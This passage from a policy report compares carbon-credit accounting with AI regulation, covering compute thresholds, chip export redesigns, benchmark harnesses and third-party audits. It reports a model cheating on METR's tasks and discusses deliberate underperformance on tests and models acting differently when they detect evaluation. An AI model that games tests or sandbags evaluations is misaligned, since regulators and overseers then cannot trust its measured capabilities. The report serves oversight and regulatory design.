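Resource shuffling is harder to stop. China exported 11.2 million tonnes of covered goods to the EU in 2025. Neder estimates that the charge on them would be €1,385 million a year by 2034 if the goods were as carbon-intensive as the Chinese average, but only €303 million if China sent its cleanest products to Europe. This would be easy because China's covered exports of flat steel to the EU are only 0.8% of its production. A single low-carbon plant using half scrap could supply nearly all of them. Other buyers would get the dirtier steel, and China's emissions could stay the same.

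The new deal includes measures against "harmful" shuffling. Mondaq's *EU's CBAM Downstream Extension And Anti-Circumvention Amendments* (2026) describes the definition that EU governments had agreed in June. It covers a producer that deliberately sends the EU the output of its cleanest sites, has no strategy for decarbonising the rest, and pays no comparable carbon price at home. For high-risk goods and countries, the importer would have to show that no such shuffling had happened. The word "harmful" matters because the charge is supposed to reward clean steel, and higher demand for it might pay for more clean mills. But a producer could avoid the definition by writing a decarbonisation strategy, before it has built any clean mills.

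### Training abroad and selling in Europe

Like the border charge, the EU's AI Act reaches beyond the EU. The European Commission applies the act's duties to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Offering the model as a download or selling access over the internet counts as placing it on the market. Developers who move training outside the EU therefore still have these duties if they offer the model to European customers.

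A developer can avoid the EU's duties by giving up its customers there. Meta's licence for Llama 4 withholds the right to use the models from people and companies based in the EU. When Meta first announced in 2024 that it would hold back such models, it blamed the unpredictability of European regulation, and its dispute with regulators at the time was mainly about personal data. This is a case of a developer withdrawing from the EU's reach, but it is not evidence that Meta was responding to the compute threshold.

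A European company might still build such a model into its own product. The company then becomes the model's provider if the original developer had clearly excluded the EU, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). This is much like making the steel importer responsible for the mill's emissions. But an importer that can't get data from the mill can use a default value, while a company that can't get a developer's training records has no default safety test to use instead.

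Activity outside the European market also undermines the border charge less than it undermines the AI Act. The charge doesn't cover steel made and used in China, but that steel gives its buyers no cost advantage in Europe. An AI model that nobody sells in Europe could still help a criminal elsewhere attack a European hospital's computers.

### Developers below the line

Activity can also move to a company the law exempts, without crossing a border. Suppose safeguards on a leading model stop 1,000 people from using it for fraud, and 300 of them switch to another company's model that lacks safeguards. By analogy with carbon, the leakage rate is 30%. Nobody has measured such a rate for AI.

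It can be high only if the other model is good enough. The most likely substitutes are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. In October 2025 Epoch AI used an index that combines many benchmarks to estimate that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported a gap of four to eight months that December. Measures other than Epoch AI's index give longer delays, and the gap may have changed since these estimates.

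Within months, the compute needed for a capability can fall below a regulatory threshold. If it falls to a third each year, a model that took 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP can be matched six months later with about 8.7 × 10^24. Only the first model is above the EU's threshold. However, this would be leakage only if the law had caused developers or users to move, and followers would catch up anyway by copying published methods.

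The American states exempt companies with low revenue from the heavier duties, so a larger company could in theory avoid these duties by having a small partner train and release a model. Because the states count affiliates' revenue, a company can't do this through its own subsidiary, but it might be able to through an independent firm. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* would treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer, since otherwise each could train the model a little further and pass it on by publishing the weights. Companies that cooperated without an agreement would still count as separate developers.

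### Who owns a modified model

The EU draws the line between the company that trains a model and companies that modify it at a third of the original training compute. If a company modifying a model can't find out how much compute the original training used, the EU's guidelines use a third of the legal threshold instead. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, that is a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other models.

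A company above the limit has to document only its own changes, unless the original model poses systemic risk, in which case it takes on all the duties that come with that. Several modifications below the limit can still add up to a large one:

| Step | Compute added (× 10^24 FLOP) | Running total (× 10^24 FLOP) | Share of original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | 9 | 9 | |
| Company A | 2.7 | 11.7 | 30% |
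| Company B | 2.7 | 14.4 | 30% |
| Company C | 2.7 | 17.1 | 30% |

The original developer released a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. The final model's total is well above that, but under the one-third test none of the three later companies counts as a provider. The Commission could still designate the model, and the test is only a guide, so a regulator might object if the companies had planned this together. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this.

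California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have set a separate, lower limit for further work on a model that was already covered. That would have caught a company making a large modification to a very large model, even if it added much less than a third.

### Nvidia's chips for China

In October 2022 the US government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence if it had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each value.

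Nvidia's A100 met both criteria. Within about a month, the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but slower links between chips. It later modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800. Nvidia openly described the A800 as passing the government's test.

| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB/s) | Caught by 2022 limits? | Caught by 2023 limits? |
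|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | yes | yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | no | yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | yes | yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | no | yes |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 900 | no | no |

Slower links make it harder to train a large model, because thousands of chips have to keep exchanging results. But engineers can partly work around this by letting the chips calculate while they wait for data. DeepSeek, for example, trained V3 on 2,048 H800s.

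In October 2023 the government dropped the condition on link speed, which brought both chips under control. It also limited processing power relative to a chip's size, so that companies could not get around the rules by selling smaller chips in larger numbers. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored just below 2,400, one of the new limits. The H20 is much weaker for training, but its fast memory makes it good at running finished models. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 too, but in July it agreed to let sales resume.

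Nvidia's redesign of its chips for China is the clearest documented response to a limit related to compute. The A800 appeared soon after the rule targeting China and differed from the A100 mainly in the feature the rule had restricted. Nvidia had warned in August 2022 that new licence requirements could cost it $400 million in sales in a single quarter. When the limits changed, it redesigned its chips again. Nvidia arguably did what the government asked, since a limit defines what a company may sell. The H800 still had all the processing power of the chip it replaced, however, and Chinese developers went on training large models.

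A threshold on AI models gives developers less reason to do this. The export rule could block a sale, while the EU and the states only add duties. A chip maker can slow the links and leave the rest of the chip alone, and customers can buy thousands of chips that each fall below the limit. A developer that cuts training compute usually gets a weaker model, unless it can shift the work to something the rules don't count, such as training a teacher model. A similar redesign of a model would also be much harder to spot, because few leading developers publish their training compute, whereas anyone can read a chip's specifications.

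### Which routes are open

Developers gain little under the AI rules by moving a training run, since the EU's duties depend on where a model is sold, not where it was trained. The rules still leave gaps for models kept out of the European market, for companies with low revenue and for chains of small modifications. A large developer could use the first gap only by giving up European customers and the second only by handing its model to a partner, and either is a large sacrifice to avoid tests and paperwork. Smaller companies can benefit from the gaps without changing anything.

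There is no documented case of a developer using any of these routes to escape a compute threshold, while Nvidia twice redesigned its chips around an export limit. The lack of cases is only limited reassurance, because the duties on AI developers are still light compared with a ban on selling to China. Early studies of the EU's carbon market also found no leakage when carbon was cheap and most heavy industry had free allowances.

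## Setting duties by test score: benchmarks and the choice of method

Compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, so some people would rather base duties on benchmark scores, which measure capability more directly. But a score depends on how someone runs the test. In carbon markets, the companies being measured have often chosen the method, and usually one that earned them more credits.

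### Seven baselines for one forest

Until recently, most projects that sold credits for preventing deforestation used one of four methods approved by the registry Verra. *Methodological issues with deforestation baselines compromise the integrity of carbon offsets* (West, Bomfim and Haya, 2024) applied all four to the same four projects. Three of the methods left enough freedom that the researchers tried two versions of each, giving seven baselines per project. The table shows how many hectares each baseline predicted would be cleared in the first five years at two of the projects.

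| Method | Project in Brazil | Project in Peru |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's official baseline | 3,199 | 17,056 |
| VM0006, first setting | 354 | 3,742 |
| VM0006, second setting | 311 | 3,518 |
| VM0007, neural network | 8,713 | 2,843 |
| VM0007, similarity tool | 320 | 11,853 |
| VM0009 | 2,649 | 21,466 |
| VM0015, neural network | 8,362 | 2,843 |
| VM0015, similarity tool | 313 | 9,334 |

In Brazil the highest baseline is 28 times the lowest. Most of that gap comes from the choice of software used to rank land by risk of forest loss. Under VM0007 and VM0015, a developer first predicts how much forest the whole region will lose. A program then ranks every patch of land by risk, using features such as roads, rivers and slopes, and assigns the losses to the riskiest patches first. Only losses inside the project's boundary count towards its baseline, so a different ranking can add or remove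 thousands of hectares of predicted loss.

Switching from the similarity tool to the neural network raised the Brazilian baseline under VM0007 from 320 hectares to 8,713. In Peru, the same switch cut the baseline from 11,853 hectares to 2,843. Neither program always gives the higher baseline, so a developer who wanted more credits would have to run both and keep the higher result.

The methods require developers to draw several risk maps and use the most accurate one. Developers check a map by having the program "predict" a past period and comparing the result with what happened, where 100% is a perfect match. The first versions of VM0007 and VM0015 required a score of at least 40–80%, depending on the landscape, but the minimum in later versions was much lower. West, Bomfim and Haya cite a review of nine projects whose baselines all passed, even though the best map scored 11.7% and three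 scored below 1%.

Of the 28 baselines that the researchers calculated, 23 were lower than the developer's own. Some of that gap comes from differences in data. The gap is what one would expect if someone had picked a method to get a high baseline, but it doesn't prove that anyone did.

Under Verra's newer jurisdiction-wide rules, released in November 2023, independent contractors draw the risk maps. A developer can no longer choose the program, but it can still choose a forest it knows is safer than the map shows.

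### Asking people whether they use the stove

Efficient cookstoves burn less wood or charcoal than an open fire, and developers who distribute them can sell credits for the difference. The number of credits depends on how many households use the new stove, how much of their cooking they do on it and how much fuel that saves.

The cheapest way to find out whether a household uses its new stove is to ask. The default survey in one approved method asks whether the household used the stove in the past week or month. If the answer is yes, the developer earns credits as if the household will use it for every meal over the next one or two years, with a discount if the household says it also uses its old stove. The interviewers work for the developer, and people tend to tell whoever gave them a stove that they use it.

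*Pervasive over-crediting from cookstove offset methodologies* (Gill-Wiehl, Kammen and Haya, 2024) examined 51 projects in 25 countries. The projects reported that people were using 86% of the stoves and cooking 98% of their meals on them. Independent studies of similar projects, which used repeated surveys, photographs and sensors, found 58% and 52%. Multiplying each pair gives the share of possible meals that people cooked on the new stoves, which was 84% by the developers' figures and 30% by the independent ones. By this comparison, the developers' surveys overstated use almost threefold, before anyone had estimated how much wood a stove saves.

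The researchers recalculated the credits with figures from the published literature. The projects had received 26.7 million credits for about 2.9 million tonnes of real reductions, so they were over-credited 9.2 times. This matches the 11% that Probst and colleagues give for cookstoves, though the two teams overlap and the agreement is not independent confirmation. The result varied greatly with the method of measurement:

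| How the developer measured use | Fuel | Times over-credited (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Short surveys (AMS-II-G) | firewood | 23.5 (0–49.3) |
| Short surveys (Gold Standard, simplified) | firewood | 19.8 (2.5–37.2) |
| Weighing fuel in a sample of kitchens, plus surveys | firewood | 8.9 (0–26.9) |
| Meters or fuel sales records | wood pellets | 1.5 (0.6–2.4) |

The intervals are wide, and the last row covers only three projects, which used a different fuel. Still, the order is as expected, and better measurement seems to remove most of the excess.

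Metering doesn't remove all of it, because a meter records how much fuel is used, not where it came from. Credits should cover only wood that forests do not replace. Better estimates of the share that isn't replaced had been available for eight years, yet every project in the sample used a higher value, on average three times as high. Some developers also kept records of fuel purchases but left them out of the calculation. Gill-Wiehl and colleagues take this as evidence that developers respond to their financial incentives, and such a consistent pattern is hard to explain as honest error.

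The researchers would like the market to fund only the cleanest stoves, most of which need fuel that households have to buy. In *Excluding poorest is not the answer to over-crediting in the cookstoves sector*, four cookstove practitioners, including Roth and Masera, welcome the scrutiny but object that the poorest must not lose out. For simple wood stoves, developers could follow the researchers' other suggestion and replace survey answers with cautious figures from the literature. This would cost nothing, but it would give a well-run project no credit for being better than average.

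### How a benchmark threshold would work

The EU's AI Act lets the Commission use benchmarks to judge whether a model is among the most advanced, but doesn't specify which benchmarks or what score. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) suggest a way to fill this gap in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*. They wrote it as outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, so it isn't official policy. However, it belongs to a series that the Joint Research Centre (2025) expects to inform work under the act.

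They propose a basket of six public tests, covering general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), difficult science questions (GPQA-diamond), competition mathematics (MATH-level-5), short programming tasks (HumanEval), repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified) and machine-learning engineering (MLE-bench). To combine the scores, they use principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted mix of tests that accounts for most of the variation between models. With the first four tests and more than 30 models, they get these weights:

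| Test | Weight |
|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 |
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 |
| MATH-level-5 | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 |

Each test result is a fraction between 0 and 1. A model's combined score is the weighted sum of its four results, minus 5.25. The regulator would choose a reference model it considers just advanced enough to regulate, and that model's score would become the threshold. In Hobbhahn and colleagues' example, the reference model is OpenAI's GPT-4o and the threshold is 0.99.

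Suppose a model gets 75% on MMLU-Pro, 50% on GPQA-diamond, 50% on the mathematics test and 90% on HumanEval. Its combined score is 1.95 + 1.64 + 1.15 + 1.78 − 5.25, or about 1.27, so the duties apply. If the model got 17 more of GPQA-diamond's 198 questions wrong, its combined score would fall to just under 0.99 and the duties would no longer apply.

To save money, developers would run the tests in stages. In the illustration, a model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro is exempt without taking the harder tests. A developer seeking an exemption would therefore need a low score on only one test.

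The basket of tests would need frequent updates. Hobbhahn and colleagues would drop a test once the three best models were within one percentage point of the maximum score, and review the tests and the threshold every six months. When they proposed the basket, they already suspected that HumanEval had become so easy that it no longer separated the leading models.

### One model, several scores

Even with an agreed test, someone has to decide how to connect the model to it. The connecting software, called a harness, determines what information the model receives, what it can retain and how long it can work.

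ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how efficiently the model solves them compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two sets of results for OpenAI's newest flagship model. With the "Standard" harness, which is the same for every developer, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. With the "Provider Adapter" harness, it also keeps its hidden reasoning between moves, and the software condenses long histories instead of cutting them off.

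| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The same model can therefore score anywhere from 17.5% to 99.9%. If a law imposed duties starting at a score of 70%, Astra would be exempt in every row of the first column and covered in every row of the second. The difference is not due to higher spending, since the 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000.

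OpenAI had argued for the second kind of harness in a July post, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its engineers found that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. When they kept the reasoning and condensed the history, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. They pointed out that OpenAI's products use these settings.

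That is a good argument, even though OpenAI benefits from it. ARC Prize now publishes both figures, because the first allows a fair comparison between companies and the second shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. Readers can easily mix them up. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with a 7.8% score for Sol from the other harness.

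The higher figure is more useful to a regulator concerned with danger, because a criminal who buys access to the model also gets the memory features. But if the regulator uses that figure, the developer designs part of the test that determines its own duties.

The scoring rules can matter as much as the harness. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes cheated, so METR had to decide what to do with those attempts:

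| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated leaves no data for several of the long tasks that would be most informative about a model this strong. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more.

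METR's usual rule makes sense for research, because a model that exploits a flaw in the scoring hasn't shown that it can do the work. But if a legal duty used the same rule with a threshold of 40 hours, Sol would be exempt partly because it cheated. Most regulators would want to look more closely at a model that cheated.

### Choosing which scores to publish

A developer can also run a fair test many times and publish only the result it likes. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, described this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one. Some large developers, including Meta before it released Llama 4, had privately tested many versions of a model and could choose which results appeared. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

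A developer that tests several versions of a model and reports only the best score can gain from chance alone. Suppose ten versions are equally good, and random error typically moves a test score by two points either way. The highest of the ten scores will on average be about three points above the versions' true level. The developer has reported a genuine result, but testing that version again would on average give a lower score.

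Some tests are faulty to begin with. OpenAI helped to create SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, and announced in February 2026 that it was no longer a good measure of programming ability. It had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had checks that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. The faulty checks understate models' ability and the leaked problems overstate it, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

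The basket that Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed includes a 50-problem sample from this set. If the sample had the same share of faulty problems as the full set, about eight of the 50 would be useless.

### When a low score pays

Cookstove developers always want to report large emissions savings, because every extra tonne earns them a credit. AI developers currently want high scores too, because high scores help sell models. But if a high score brought legal duties, a developer near the threshold would want a lower one. Evidence that developers inflate scores for marketing shows that scores are easy to change, but it doesn't show what developers would do under a benchmark threshold. Most of the methods for raising scores can also lower them. For example, the developer with ten equally good versions could just as easily report the lowest score, which would be three points too low.

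Hobbhahn and colleagues write that a developer could lower a model's score either by training it to do badly on the tests or by testing it badly, for example with a poor harness. They expect reputation to discourage both, because customers would take a low score as a sign of a weak model.

Reputation constrains a developer only if customers and the regulator see the same score. A developer in Astra's position could advertise 99.9%, report 62.7% to the regulator and describe both figures truthfully, much as a company can report two emissions totals for the same electricity. Customers also give little weight to some of the tests that matter most for safety, such as how well a chatbot answers questions about dangerous viruses. A regulator could partly address these problems by treating the highest score a developer has published anywhere as its minimum score for legal purposes.

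A model may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested, whatever its developer intends.

### Ways to make scores harder to bend

The simplest remedy is to take the choice of method away from the developer, as Verra did with its risk maps. Hobbhahn and colleagues specify most of the settings for their question-and-answer tests. The model has to reason step by step without worked examples, and for most tests the developer averages three full runs, which makes it hard to pick a lucky or unlucky one. For programming tests, the model would get at least a command line, Python and a tool for editing files.

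They think a modest harness is good enough, because the regulator only needs to compare models with one another. The ARC-AGI-3 results make this less certain. A fixed harness can suit one model much better than another, which distorts the comparison as well as the scores. The protocol would have to change as developers find new ways to use their models, and until it did, it would understate what the newest models can do.

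If developers have to test their own models, the questions must be public, and public questions end up in training data. A regulator could keep a hidden test set of similar questions and run it itself. A model that does much better on the public set than on the hidden one has probably trained on the public questions, and one that does much worse may have learned to fail them. The regulator would need access to the model and enough staff to run the hidden test, but a developer that ran it on its own servers could see the questions.

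Outside testers would help address deliberate underperformance, whoever pays them. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that if the regulator gets a substantially better score with the methods the developer claimed to use, the regulator's score should count. This would catch a developer that ran the test carelessly but not one that followed a weak protocol exactly, so the regulator should also be free to try stronger methods.

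The last remedy is to use compute and test scores together, since compute is known earlier and scores measure something closer to the danger. But if duties apply only to models that exceed both thresholds, adding a test makes the duties easier to avoid, because a developer can stay below either one. The developer has to stay below both if exceeding either one triggers the duties.

An "either" rule would also cover some models that compute thresholds miss. The distilled student described earlier had an official total of 6 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's threshold, but it would still face the duties if it matched the reference model on the tests. The drawback is that developers of many small, harmless models would have to run at least the first test. Hobbhahn and colleagues would limit this burden by using a smaller sample of a test's problems whenever the full test would take more than about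 $1,000 or three days of skilled work.

### Who chooses the test today

None of the compute-based laws sets a numerical benchmark threshold, so the risk that developers will choose a favourable test method lies mostly in proposed rules. The exception is California, where large developers set their own risk thresholds, so a developer can write its plan around a test and set-up that suit its models.

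If a government did adopt a benchmark threshold, a developer could avoid the duties more easily than under a compute threshold. Training with less compute usually produces a weaker model, whereas testing with a poor harness lowers the score without making the model less capable. The range of Astra's scores suggests that even a developer whose model was far above the threshold might be able to get under it this way.

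No documented case exists of an AI developer lowering a score to escape a legal duty, which is unsurprising because hardly any legal duty depends on a score. Cookstove developers could choose among approved methods and had money at stake, and they received about nine carbon credits for every tonne of emissions they saved. If a government lets AI developers choose their own tests and harnesses, it should expect the scores to be similarly unreliable, but too low instead of too high.

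## Checking the reported numbers: who verifies and who pays

Even if a regulator chooses a good measure and defines it carefully, a company can still report a false number. Carbon markets use outside verifiers to prevent this, but the company being checked usually picks and pays the verifier. The audits now planned for AI developers look likely to work the same way.

### Two kinds of carbon verifier

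Before a power station in the EU's carbon market can report its emissions, a national authority must approve its monitoring plan, which lists its fuels, meters and emission factors. Each year an accredited verifier checks the station's emissions report, and the station hands in one allowance for each tonne emitted. If it falls short, it pays a penalty of €100 per missing allowance, which rises with inflation, and still owes the allowances. A station that was 10,000 allowances short would pay at least €1 million in penalties, plus €700,000 for the allowances if they cost €70 each.

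Developers who sell voluntary offset credits also need a verifier, which they choose from the registry's approved list. But registries such as Verra charge a fee for each credit they issue, so the developer and the registry both earn more when a project produces more credits. The verifier would like the developer to hire it again, and the voluntary market has no equivalent of the €100 penalty.

The power station also hires and pays its verifier, so payment alone can't explain why its figures are easier to trust. Its verifier can compare the report with fuel invoices, and a government is prepared to punish a shortfall. A forest project's verifier can confirm that the developer followed an approved method, but the credits are still inflated if the method allows a generous baseline.

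### Changing the auditors' pay in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when companies pay their own auditors comes from a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, which dealt with industrial air and water pollution, not carbon. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how auditors were chosen and paid.

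Since 1996 Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year and sent the readings to the regulator. The regulator could bar a dishonest auditor, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably skipped some of the samples.

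The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half stayed in the old system. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees per plant.
3. They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
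4. In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To check the auditors' honesty under the old system, the researchers also had the engineers repeat some of the auditors' readings. About 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. The auditors placed about 37% of readings just within the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, while the engineers found about 10% in that range. *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013) reports that 59% of plants broke the law on particulates, a kind of air pollution, but standard audits caught only 7%.

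Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Audit firms that worked in both systems at once reported more violations at the plants where they had been assigned at random, so the improvement didn't come from recruiting more honest auditors.

The plants also polluted less. Duflo and colleagues measured a fall of 0.21 standard deviations (a unit based on how much readings vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that several of them belong to, puts the fall at 28%. Nearly all of it was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The result also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old audit system. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings shrank the fall to 0.11 standard deviations.

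The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Those plants also faced the greatest risk of severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of its actions against plants that exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% when the excess was under half the limit. Honest reporting changed what plants did only where the regulator was likely to act on it.

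The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that they helped, but every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time. Two years is also too short to learn whether the engineers would eventually start colluding with the auditors. Still, the changes were tentatively estimated to cost $1,300 per plant, against benefits of $7,300.

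Gujarat's regulator approved the reform in 2012 and put it into effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development projects. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither the plants nor officials can choose them.

A similar reform would help carbon markets where a verifier can take a second reading, as with a cookstove or a gas meter. It would help much less with forest baselines, because nobody can measure the forest that would have existed without the project. Training compute is closer to the Gujarat chimneys than to a forest baseline, because the chips actually performed some number of operations. But nobody can measure that number again once training has finished, so an auditor has to rely on records.

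### Two estimates of one training run

A regulator can estimate training compute in two ways and compare the results. The architecture method multiplies the model's parameter count by the number of training tokens, then by six. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their rated speed and the share of that speed they achieved.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 90 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The architecture method gives 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer uses 4,000 Nvidia H100s, each rated at about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second, for 60 days at 40% of their rated speed. The hardware method gives 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP, so the two estimates support each other.

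Now suppose the electricity bills show that the chips ran for 90 days. The hardware estimate rises to 1.23 × 10^25, which is 50% higher than the architecture estimate and above the EU's threshold. The developer may have left out a round of reinforcement learning, or the chips may have spent a month on experiments that the Commission doesn't count. A regulator can't tell which from the mismatch alone, but it can ask the developer to explain the difference.

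The check is not very sensitive. Chips typically achieve between 20% and 60% of their rated speed when training language models, so 4,000 H100s running for 60 days could have performed between 4.1 × 10^24 and 1.23 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues note that honest estimates by the two methods can differ by up to a factor of two. They would treat a mismatch as evidence of a violation only if it were implausibly large, such as more than tenfold, but most disputes near a threshold would involve far smaller differences.

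The Commission's exclusions make the hardware method harder to use. A log of chip activity covers everything the chips did, including training reward models, which the Commission excludes. To separate excluded work from the rest, a developer would have to run it on different chips or keep detailed records of each job. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulators, partly because it reveals fewer trade secrets, and therefore advise against excluding particular techniques.

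Comparing estimates is also much better at catching mistakes than fraud. A developer that wanted to deceive the regulator could understate both the amount of training text and the chip time, and the two false estimates would agree. A third estimate, based on electricity use, would make this harder, though the developer might supply that figure too.

### What a 30% margin allows

The European Commission accepts any method of estimating compute if the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used anywhere from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, and the top of that range is above the 10^25 threshold.

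The same is true of any report above about 7.7 × 10^24, since 30% more than that is 10^25. A developer in this range could report honestly, stay within the margin and still have a model that should be subject to the extra duties. The error can also go the other way, so a model reported at 1.2 × 10^25 may have used only 8.4 × 10^24.

Some margin of error is unavoidable because developers have to make their estimates before training ends. But they aren't entitled to report the bottom of the range, since the Commission asks for their best judgement and expects them to document their assumptions and the uncertainty. A developer can still lower its estimate by adjusting several assumptions slightly. If the developer above assumed that its chips achieved 35% of their rated speed instead of 40%, its estimate would fall from 8.2 × 10^24 to 7.2 × 10^24, and the whole 30% range would fit under the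 threshold.

Carbon accounting is much stricter where the quantity is easy to meter. The largest plants in the EU's carbon market generally have to measure the fuel they burn to within 1.5%. But precision also matters more for these plants, because even a small error changes how much they pay.

### What outsiders can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains that cloud providers, which rent out chips, already log how many chips a customer uses, of what type and for how long, because they need this information to bill customers. Customers would find these records very hard to falsify.

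Billing records give an upper limit on how much training a customer could have done. A customer that rented 500 H100s for 60 days can't have performed more than 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, even at full speed, so a regulator could rule it out. The customer with 4,000 chips could have performed up to 2.1 × 10^25, so the bill alone wouldn't be enough to rule it out. Providers can learn more from power use and network traffic. In one set of experiments, software identified types of AI work with 95% accuracy, but the researchers had run most of the jobs themselves and nobody was trying to fool the software.

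Cloud records have large gaps. A company that uses its own data centre has no cloud bill, and several leading developers are part of a cloud company or closely tied to one. A customer could also split its training between providers, much as money launderers split a large deposit into small ones. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need other governments' help to demand their records. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could instead voluntarily ask their cloud providers for records to prove their reports are accurate.

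Finding a training run that nobody has declared is harder. Erben and colleagues describe several options:

- Cloud providers could verify the identity of customers who rent very large amounts of compute, as banks do with their customers.
- Regulators could map large groups of chips using company announcements, chip sales, satellite images and electricity use.
- A model's test results could give a rough estimate of its training compute, which would help with spot checks.
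- Employees could report violations, with protection under EU whistleblower law.

The United States tried some of this with a 2023 executive order that required companies to report very large computing clusters. The government revoked the order in January 2025.

Chips that securely count their own operations would provide much stronger evidence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that these would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Current H100s have counters, but these are designed to find faults, not to resist tampering.

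For now, regulators mostly have to take the developer's word. Ansari found in April 2026 that the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on compute figures that developers reported and had no independent technical way to check them.

The Commission gained stronger legal powers that August. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order a developer to withdraw it and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), refusing a request for information is itself an offence. These powers let the Commission ask for chip logs and the assumptions behind an estimate, but they don't give it its own means of measurement. The fine also depends on the Commission's judgement, whereas the charge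 for each missing carbon allowance is fixed.

### Who hires the AI auditors

Several new arrangements would bring outsiders into AI companies. Illinois's SB 315 goes furthest in law by requiring large developers to get an independent audit every year from 2028. In California, the 2025 text of AB 1405 would have made people who carry out legally required AI audits register with a state agency, and would have let the public report misconduct. A register can keep out unqualified or disgraced auditors, but a company can still choose the most lenient one on it.

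The other arrangements are voluntary. In September 2026 Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House accord that includes an external auditor for each company, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, so a company that disliked its auditor could replace the auditor or leave the accord. That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also committed his company in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to letting outside evaluators work inside it. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this. Embedded evaluators could see much more than someone who visits once a year, but they would depend on the company for access.

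As far as is known, none of these arrangements assigns auditors at random, pays them from a common fund or has a second team repeat part of the work. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every audit market they knew of, the company being checked hired the auditor, so AI companies that hire their own auditors would be following a long-standing practice.

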